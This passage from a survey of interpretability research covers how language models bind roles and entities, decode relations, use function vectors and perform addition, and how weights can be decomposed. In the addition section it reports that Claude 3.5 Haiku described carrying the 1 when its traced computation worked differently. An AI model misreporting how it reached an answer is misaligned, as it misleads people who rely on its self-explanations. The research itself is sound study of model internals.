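Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads in each, completed 95% of 2,000 prompts like these correctly. By patching one head at a time, Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

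1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third word of each example. They compare it with the two words before it and mark which role it repeats.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They gather the roles from the examples and predict the role of the missing word.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished pattern and copy it to the output.

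For prompt 1, the first group of heads marks "cup" and "hat" as A, the second group (the symbolic induction heads) predicts another A, and the third retrieves "map". Both prompts have the answer "map", so copying the symbolic induction heads' outputs from one prompt to the other would have no effect if those outputs carried the answer itself. But copying them pushed the model towards "jar".

The symbols may be simple. Yang and colleagues propose that a symbol abstraction head copies the relative position of the matching word, so "A" would mean roughly "the same as the first word in this example".

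The heads' attention patterns fitted this account. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the third words of the examples, and retrieval heads attended to the word the model was about to produce.

Yang and colleagues also compared each group's outputs across prompts built from 40 sets of tokens. If the outputs represented only roles, they should be similar whenever the role was the same. If they represented only tokens, they should be similar whenever the token was the same. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the similarities they measured:

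| Heads | Prediction from roles | Prediction from tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

A linear probe trained on the outputs of the first two groups told the roles apart with about 98% accuracy on prompts made of entirely different tokens. The role pattern was weaker when the model answered wrongly, falling from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads and from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads. So the heads still represented roles fairly well on many of the prompts the model got wrong.

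Finally, Yang and colleagues ablated the heads in order of their patching scores. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for all three groups. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get a similar effect. The model therefore depends on the high-scoring heads for this task. But they did not test the ablated model on any other task, and because they averaged the results for ABA and ABB, the experiment does not show whether the model could lose one rule and keep the other, as a double dissociation would require.

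### Do the same heads serve other rules?

The three groups also appeared in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which all performed almost perfectly with ten examples in the prompt. Four versions of GPT-2 did worse, and had few symbol abstraction heads for ABA patterns and none for ABB. The transformer that Li and Webb traced had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. A rule-dependent rotation of its activations moved the right word into position for output. The three-stage arrangement is therefore common in large models, but a network can apply the same rule in another way.

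Yang and colleagues tried two harder tasks on Llama 3.1 70B. In letter-string problems, the model had to change "i j k" to "i j l", replacing the last letter with its successor, or change "j k l" to "i k l", replacing the first letter with its predecessor. It solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor ones. In word-pair problems, it had to supply a synonym (77.0%) or an antonym (88.4%). Both tasks showed the same three stages in the same order, but the individual heads often differed. The next table gives the correlation between heads' patching scores, which would be 1 if their relative importance were the same in both cases:

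| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Antonym and synonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Repetition patterns and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Repetition patterns and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

Retrieval heads overlap most between rules in the same task, which makes sense because their job, fetching a word, is the same whichever rule selected it. The heads that infer the rule overlap less, and the symbolic induction heads that matter for antonyms tend to differ from those that matter for synonyms. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a strategy but that the heads are somewhat specialised. The model's reuse of heads is thus much clearer across words than across rules or tasks.

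### Marking which attribute belongs to whom

The retrieval step works only if the model keeps track of which word has which role. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this tracking, called binding, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In one of their prompts, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model must say which city Bob lives in. To do this, it has to link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

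Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it does this by adding a shared marker, or binding ID, to both members of a pair:

activation at "Bob" = code for Bob + second marker for people

activation at "Thailand" = code for Thailand + second marker for countries

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose marker matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second markers by averaging over many prompts. They then added it to one activation and subtracted it from the other, which swaps the markers and leaves the names and countries as they were. In LLaMA 30B, the percentage of answers that followed the original pairing was:

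| Markers swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of markers makes the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets restores the original answers, so the swaps do not simply damage the model. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect.

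The markers also carried over between tasks. In a version with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with markers from the original task, 80% with markers from a task about fruit and 71% with markers from one about coloured shapes. Markers from a task about biographies gave only 47%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding IDs, and the swaps worked better in larger models, but one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

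### Longer lists need more than one mechanism

A binding ID could be an arbitrary label or a record of whether a pair came first or second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a subspace that mainly encodes the order of entities and attributes and is crucial to binding. This suggested a simple account in which the model works out that Bob is in the second pair and then retrieves the second country.

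Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this account breaks down for longer lists. Their patches distinguish three ways of finding an answer. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. The other prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, then asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what those activations carry:

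| Mechanism | What the activations carry | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "The pair containing Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

A transformer that reads from left to right needs something like the reflexive mechanism. In "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" cannot travel back to "Tim", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name that already contains information about "tea". It needs a pointer to the name itself. To check that they had copied a pointer and not a finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched from a prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not output "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to, but it did output "cod" when they patched one layer later, after retrieval.

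With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Most of its errors there pointed to nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated, and which of them mattered more depended on whether the question asked for a later or an earlier item in the group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in a formula and compared its predictions with the answers of a patched Gemma 2 model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95, a purely positional account 0.44 and a uniform guess 0.50. They found a consistent mixture of the mechanisms in nine models, but ran all ten tasks on only two of them.

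This makes "fetch the item that belongs with this one" look less like a single rule. Altering only the positional mechanism would change most answers about the first and last items but far fewer about those in the middle.

### Following chains of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. A program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q, scattered among irrelevant assignments, and end with a query for the value of z. To answer, the network has to follow z to q, q to b and b to 8.

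The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% accuracy by favouring numbers on the first two lines, where the answers to long chains often appeared. Much later it learned to follow chains, and its accuracy eventually passed 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues traced the final mechanism by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. The number moved from one assignment to the next through successive layers. One attention head handled both the second and third steps, which is evidence of reuse. Numbers and variable names occupied separate subspaces. Swapping only the number subspace between programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the name subspace.

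But the network kept its early shortcut for the first line. When the answer was there, the network usually moved the number straight to the end of the program instead of passing it along the chain. Freeborn's account, in which a general rule replaces a patchwork, therefore needs a third possibility, where the general rule handles only the cases that an old shortcut gets wrong. Accuracy alone could not reveal this split, because it was high on every kind of program.

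A smaller network gives clearer evidence of one part serving several uses. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". Sums wrapped around at 59, so 40 + 30 gave 11. The first attention layer attached each variable's name to its number. The second fetched the numbers to add, whether they were written out or given as variables, and a single MLP then added them.

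The activations entering this MLP were almost the same for "b + 19" as for "17 + 19". When Exoo and colleagues isolated the MLP and the weights that feed it, this small part gave the right sum for 99.94% of all pairs of numbers. The full network also scored 99.4% on pairs that had not appeared in training in any form.

In Exoo and colleagues' network, attention does the routing that Csordás and colleagues suspected was missing from their own networks, which learned the same addition twice. The comparison is inexact because Exoo and colleagues' network only ever had to produce one sum at one place, and they analysed a single training run in detail. Researchers can test their account by changing the MLP so that sums wrap around at 60. If the account is right, this should change the answers for both numbers and variables.

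### Is this symbol processing?

Yang and colleagues call this symbol processing for two reasons. The model represents a role in the same way whichever word fills it, and it finds the answer indirectly, by predicting a role and then using it to look up a word stored elsewhere. They argue that this is at odds with Marcus's view and with descriptions of language models as "stochastic parrots" or engines of approximate retrieval. But they think it partly supports the older claim that human-like reasoning requires symbols of some kind, since the models seem to have developed their own.

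A sceptic can object that the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads aren't pure symbols, because they vary with the token as well as its role, whereas a variable in a computer program works the same way whatever it contains. Yang and colleagues accepted in the first version of their study that the model probably implements only an approximate version of the three-stage procedure. The later version leaves the question open. They answer that the outputs contain a subspace in which the role is nearly independent of the token, and that people's reasoning also depends on content.

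The comparison with people is fair, but the probe behind the first point shows only that such a subspace exists. Yang and colleagues patched whole head outputs, so they did not establish that later heads use the role and ignore the token. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* helps fill this gap by showing that patches to the symbolic induction stage still worked between prompts with no tokens in common.

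Another objection is that every token came from the model's own vocabulary, as in Li and Webb's experiments, so the task included no new symbol like "blicket". In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved that transformers can generalise to unseen symbols in some classification tasks, but only with "astonishingly large" amounts of training data. They also described tasks whose answers depend on the symbols in the input, and in which transformers fail to generalise to unseen symbols. These results do not contradict the findings on Llama, which had a vast amount of training data, but they suggest that its success may not extend to symbols it has never seen.

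There is good evidence that large models treat roles as variables when they complete simple repetition patterns. The evidence for the broader claim that their reasoning depends on such mechanisms is much weaker, because the patterns are short, the attention heads involved differ between tasks, and models also use other mechanisms for longer lists.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

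The ABA rule in these experiments lasts only as long as the prompt, but training has stored a more general procedure for comparing words, predicting a role and fetching a word. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports signs of this procedure in three model families, even when the prompt had too few examples for high accuracy. Patching in activations from runs with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Injecting function vectors, compact codes for a task, raised accuracy without examples to as much as 86%, provided the retrieval stage was intact. The model seems to use the examples to identify which rule to apply, and to apply it with machinery already in its weights.

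Patching ABB over ABA therefore changes an input to a stored procedure, much as a new tax rate does. Swapping binding IDs changes who lives where but not how the model looks up the answer. A prompt could state that the first 10 of every purchase is exempt from tax, and a model might then work out the next bill correctly. That would show that the model can follow a new rule when told to, but not that the old tax rule has its own separate part of the model, or that anyone could change it permanently without disturbing the price.

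The letter-string task combines both kinds of rule. The examples show a letter being replaced with its successor, but they do not list the alphabet, so the model must have learned in training that "l" follows "k". Yang and colleagues found that the MLPs had most of their effect in layers after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves "k" and then converts it to "l". Their patches do not show whether that conversion uses one rule for the whole alphabet or a separate memorised entry for each letter.

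## Relations and arithmetic stored by training: general rules or many special cases?

Besides the order of the alphabet, models learn relations such as "capital of" and operations such as addition during training. No formula turns "France" into "Paris", so a model has to memorise every capital, and only its method of retrieving them can be general. Addition does follow a formula, so a model could use one procedure for every sum, memorise sums separately or do something in between.

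### One decoder for every capital

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model retrieves the same relation in the same simple way for every subject. They took the activations s at the subject ("France") in a middle layer and the final activations o, from which the model produces its answer ("Paris"). Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. Hernandez and colleagues replaced them all with one matrix W and one vector b per relation:

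o ≈ W s + b

To estimate W, they measured how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and averaged the results over eight examples. They chose b to make the approximation right on average for the same examples. They also had to multiply W by a constant above 1, because the estimate understated how much the answer should differ between subjects.

Suppose three of a country's activations encode its continent, capital and currency, with values 3, 7 and 2 for France and 5, 4 and 9 for Japan. The weights 0, 1 and 0 then pick out the capitals, 7 and 4, and the weights 0, 0 and 1 pick out the currencies, 2 and 9. In this example, earlier layers have already retrieved the facts, and the relation only determines which one to read.

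Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear approximation gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time on that relation. The approximation did worst on relations whose answers are the names of people or companies.

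They also inverted the approximation to edit the model's answers. To make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, they calculated which change to its activations for him should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", and made that change. For almost all relations, such edits worked more often than the approximation correctly predicted the model's answers. The model therefore uses the information that the approximation extracts. But the edit changes only which instrument the model assigns to one musician, not how it retrieves instruments.

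### What the decoders have in common

Later work makes it less likely that each relation has its own simple function, which the 2023 result suggested might be true of about half of them. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation. Decoders for the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a character trait or a university degree were almost interchangeable, with accuracies of around 65% in any combination. The occupation decoder did better on character traits than the character-trait decoder did. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as a gender or a country, rather than encoding distinct relations.

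This is a form of reuse, but the reusable part is less specific than the relation. A decoder that only extracts "a country" can't explain how a model distinguishes the country where someone was born from the one where they live.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that they could predict how well a decoder would work without using the relation. They estimated what the model OLMo-3-7B was likely to output after a neutral phrase such as "France is known for". They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as what the capital of France is. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the decoder's success. The decoder for capitals matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time, and the one for people's fathers 7.5%. As in the example with three numbers,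 a linear decoder seems to work when the subject's activations already contain the answer in a prominent form.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. A decoder can do well on the gender of names because there are only two possible answers. When Rohweder and colleagues asked the model which university each of 91 people had attended, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of them. A decoder that always produced that token would match the model 59% of the time.

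These findings don't make linear decoding an artefact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that in three models the top guess of a linear readout was right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that linear decoding works well for relations between forms of a word. But the success of linear decoding is better evidence about how models store facts than about whether they have a separate rule for each relation.

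Arithmetic relations look more regular. Christ and colleagues trained a compact network to produce decoders for relations such as "number plus 6", then used it to produce decoders for arithmetic relations it had not seen. These gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. With ordinary relations, the same method worked only when a nearly identical relation was in the training set. Replacing the language model's codes for numbers with random ones ruined the arithmetic result, so the method depends on those codes being orderly. However, the network that generalised was the one the researchers trained, so the language model itself may calculate in another way.

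### Vectors that call up a task

A function vector makes the model carry out a task itself, whereas a linear decoder imitates the retrieval of an answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted these vectors from prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites. They averaged the output of each attention head at the end of these prompts. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any task, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks.

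They then added the vector to the activations at the end of a new prompt. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, for questions that the model could answer when it had ten proper examples:

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39% | 91% | 52% | 97% |
| No examples | 6% | 58% | 8% | 84% |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like "The word 'fast' means", GPT-J gave an opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it. The vector acts like the name of a procedure that the later layers carry out. It can't contain the answers, because it is the same for every word.

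If a task vector is made of reusable parts, adding and subtracting vectors should produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They combined vectors for three tasks to make one for a fourth, naming the capital of the last country:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

With this combined vector, the model was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task and no vector. But combining vectors failed for other tasks. With a combined vector, the model translated the last word into French correctly only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples, and gave the last word's opposite correctly 7% of the time, compared with 25%. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) added together specially trained vectors for opposites and French translation. The sum was competitive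 on the combined task, but worse than a vector trained directly for that task.

Later studies found these methods less reliable. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested this and related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many showed no improvement. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found large differences between models on the same task. A vector for naming a word's broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", worked 90% of the time in one model and 9% in another. Where vectors worked, they usually transferred well to prompts with different wording. They worked best on tasks that a model could already do without examples, so they seem to call up existing abilities rather than supply new ones.

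A task can also have more than one vector. According to *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), written instructions and worked examples of the same task activate partly different heads and produce different vectors. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, split vectors for classification tasks into two main parts. In tests on two-label tasks, one part mainly made the model favour the permitted labels over other words, and the other affected which label it chose.

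The best evidence of reuse in this line of work comes from translation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then suppressed the activity for opposites and added activity for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in each language. They had to add the synonym activity at about four times its natural strength before it took effect, so the experiment is better evidence of what the later layers can do with such a signal than of how they normally receive it.

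### Two steps or one

A function vector shows that a model can carry out a task, but not whether it does so in steps or directly, which was the difference between the two shop-bill networks. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the intermediate result in two-step tasks. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite usually became readable in the middle layers before the Spanish answer appeared. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they found almost no trace of the director's name, even when the year was right.

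A model can solve two tasks of the same form differently. For example, "add 100 and double" and "add 10 and double" left different traces of the intermediate sum. The model more often went directly to the answer when one fixed shift could turn its representations of the inputs into its representations of the answers. This relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. The model may still have computed an intermediate result in a form that the method can't read, although a second method gave similar results.

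A model can also use both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a path through "Texas" alongside a direct shortcut to "Austin". Replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the two-step path affected the answer.

### Three accounts of addition

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models add with a bag of heuristics. They sorted individual neurons by the pattern that activated each one, such as a result within a certain range or with certain digits. For example, one neuron in a late layer most strongly favoured the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and they classified it as a detector for results between 4 and 6. For 36 + 59, a detector for results in the nineties, another for results ending in 5, and many others might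 all favour 95, so no single neuron has to perform addition in general.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified procedure. In three mid-sized models, they found that each number lies on a generalised helix, a curve that rises steadily as it circles with several different periods. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 and 6 are at the same angle. To add two numbers, a model adds their angles:

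period 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same as 180°, the angle for 5

period 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the angle for 95

This is the method the small modular-addition network learned, but here it appears in models trained on general text. Interventions showed that the helix strongly affects the models' answers in addition and subtraction and has some effect in multiplication and division.

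Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model, which imitates the original with a large set of features that are each active on few inputs and are often easy to interpret. They then traced which features influenced the answer. Two paths run in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
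2. On the exact path, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so together the paths select 95. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the approximate path supplies the tens digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It probably learned that explanation from its training data, and the explanation is not evidence of how it calculates.

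### A narrow part with many uses

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was active, too, in references to the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can work out the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

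The feature is therefore reusable across contexts, but it covers only one of the 55 entries in a table of single-digit sums, counting a + b and b + a as one entry. Its reuse does not show that it contains the whole rule for addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more widely shared part in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared ordinary sums with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. The model treated August as 8, calculated 6 + 8 = 14 and converted 14 to February, rather than stepping around a circle of 12 months.

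Activation patching supports this. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from a question about August into a sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never with a month, so the activations carried a number at that point.

They traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups that each work with one period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a summary of the same research, works through 6 + 8:

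period 2: 0 + 0 = 0

period 5: 1 + 3 = 4

period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

These results fit both 4 and 14, so the model also needs longer periods to tell them apart. The evidence for the longer periods is less complete, and Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed some of the neurons involved. They also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute.

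### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same kind of mechanism at different levels. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Either one alone looks like a heuristic, and removing both makes the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity. But together with the other groups of neurons, they help specify a position on several circles, as the helix account requires. The parallel paths in Claude are also consistent with this, because a circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit exactly, while one with a long period gives the approximate size of the sum.

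Removing part of the mechanism could distinguish a lookup table from a rotation. If Claude has a separate entry for 6 + 9, removing it should disrupt 36 + 59 but not 37 + 58, which also equals 95 but uses the entry for 7 + 8. If Claude rotates angles, removing part of the mechanism should affect both sums. The feature for 6 + 9 doesn't show that Claude uses a table, because the replacement model is trained to favor rarely active features and may therefore divide a smooth operation into many separate entries. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The studies examined different models, so more than one account could be right.

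The difference would matter to someone who wanted to make every sum come out 1 higher. If the network adds by rotation, turning the output circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees respectively might be enough. If it uses a table, the editor would have to change every entry, as well as the approximate path wherever the change crossed a ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the shared mechanism would also alter month calculations, so six months after August would become March instead of February. To change only sums, the editor would have to intervene where the network handles the two tasks separately.

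Models can temporarily add 1 to their answers to addition problems. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose example sums were all 1 too high, and found that models could infer the extra step and apply it to new sums. Several attention heads each supplied part of the function vector for this step. Models apply the step after ordinary addition, and it leaves the stored addition rule unchanged.

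### How much do tasks share?

Researchers know exactly what two addition tasks should have in common, but the operation shared by two language tasks is often harder to define. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compared two language tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model had to work out who received something, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". In the other, it had to name the colour of one object in a list. About 78% of the attention heads important to one task were also important to the other. This overlap makes sense because both tasks involve choosing one item from the prompt and ignoring the alternatives.

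But Yang and colleagues found that the heads for inferring a rule overlapped much less between their tasks, so 78% is not a general estimate. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that a model does or doesn't reuse the same parts in a new setting. Its experiments found partial reuse between symbolic and written versions of a task, but both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared parts might have weighed the evidence or merely produced the answer.

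Researchers can also encourage reuse. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers took a small transformer trained to add whole numbers, whose workings they had fully verified, and inserted it into a larger untrained network. They then trained the combined network on addition and subtraction, and it used the addition circuits extensively for both. This shows that training can build on an existing part, but not that a network would have created such a part without help.

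### Mechanism and accuracy are separate questions

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model adds by a general rule, because a complete table of two-digit sums would also give correct answers, and a model with a general adder can still make mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the model's activations from month questions it had answered wrongly and copied them into its processing of an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. This suggests that it had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 into June.

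These studies examined models answering in a single pass, with no written working, so they are weak evidence of how well current models calculate. A model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in the text and reuse them. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models failed a two-step task after getting both steps right separately. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o, which answers directly, and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons in writing first. The lower rate could come from better use of the same stored operations, so it does not show that o4-mini has more general rules in its weights.

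## Splitting a network's weights into parts

Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model may have split addition into entries, such as the one for 6 + 9, that Claude itself does not have. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the network's own weights.

Activations are the results of a computation, whereas the weights, together with the network's nonlinear steps, carry it out. An activation that encodes a tax of 1.20 doesn't show whether the network multiplied or looked up a stored answer, but the weights that produced it should. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) add in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that training changes the weights, which makes them a natural place to look for what the network has learned. For example, they expect the fact that the sky is blue to correspond to a single direction in the space of all the weights, even though it may involve neurons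 in several layers. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output when the network uses the fact, but removing that part of the weights should have no effect when the network doesn't use it, which is close to what this report means by separable.

### Two ways to split the same matrix

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Recent versions of parameter decomposition write it as a sum of very simple matrices:

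W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix that adds one direction, u, to the output in proportion to how much of another direction, v, is in the input.

Suppose a matrix receives a bill's price and the delivery distance in kilometres. It returns a tax of 10% of the price and a delivery charge of 2 per kilometre. One way to split it is into a tax piece that reads only the price and a delivery piece that reads only the distance. Another uses one piece that reads price + distance and one that reads price − distance:

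tax = 0.05 × (price + distance) + 0.05 × (price − distance)

delivery = 1 × (price + distance) − 1 × (price − distance)

Both splits add up to the same matrix, but they need different numbers of pieces when a customer collects the notebooks priced at 12, so that the distance is zero. The first split needs only its tax piece. The second needs both pieces, because each supplies half the tax and their delivery charges of 12 and −12 have to cancel out. Preferring few pieces on each input therefore favours the split that matches the rules. This preference would give little help if every bill included a delivery, because both splits would then usually need two pieces, so the method works only if the data include cases where one rule applies without the other.

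### Removing unneeded pieces in any combination

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a good decomposition:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output the same.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

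A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the piece may run at any strength. With g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0.

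For the collected notebooks, the tax piece has g = 1 and the delivery piece has g = 0. If r is 0.3, the delivery piece runs at 30% strength, but the bill stays the same because there is no delivery distance. In the mixed split, marking the second piece as unneeded would fail because, at 30% strength, it would leave a tax of 0.78 and a delivery charge of 8.40 on a collected order.

Testing every combination rules out a decomposition that would otherwise look perfect. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate piece for each training example. Each piece reproduces the network's output on its own example and counts as unneeded on all the others. One last piece, unneeded on every example, makes the total equal the original weights.

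A network trained on three bills might have a single weight of 0.1, which multiplies the price to give the tax. That weight can be split into one piece of 0.1 for each bill and a leftover piece of −0.2, which still add up to 0.1. Each bill's tax is correct when only its own piece is on, but the decomposition has turned one general rule into a lookup table with three entries. If the second bill's piece is also turned on during the first bill, the tax on the notebooks wrongly doubles from 1.20 to 2.40.

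A small set of parts can therefore reproduce a network's output without being parts that the network uses, even if they belong to a set that adds up to the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that the subnetworks researchers find with trained weight masks would pass the stricter test, because those masks are trained for only one setting, in which everything else is removed. If a network had separate weights for each bill, one part per bill could pass the test, so the example doesn't show that networks never use lookup tables.

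### Small networks with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues published the first version of this method in January 2025. It split the network into components, each of which had a value for every weight and so took up as much memory as the whole network. The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, and researchers had to choose in advance how many to keep.

The method was tested on small networks for which the expected answer could be worked out. One network compressed 40 features into 10 numbers and then reconstructed them. Each feature used its own column of the weight matrix, so the columns were the expected components. The columns the method recovered pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short.

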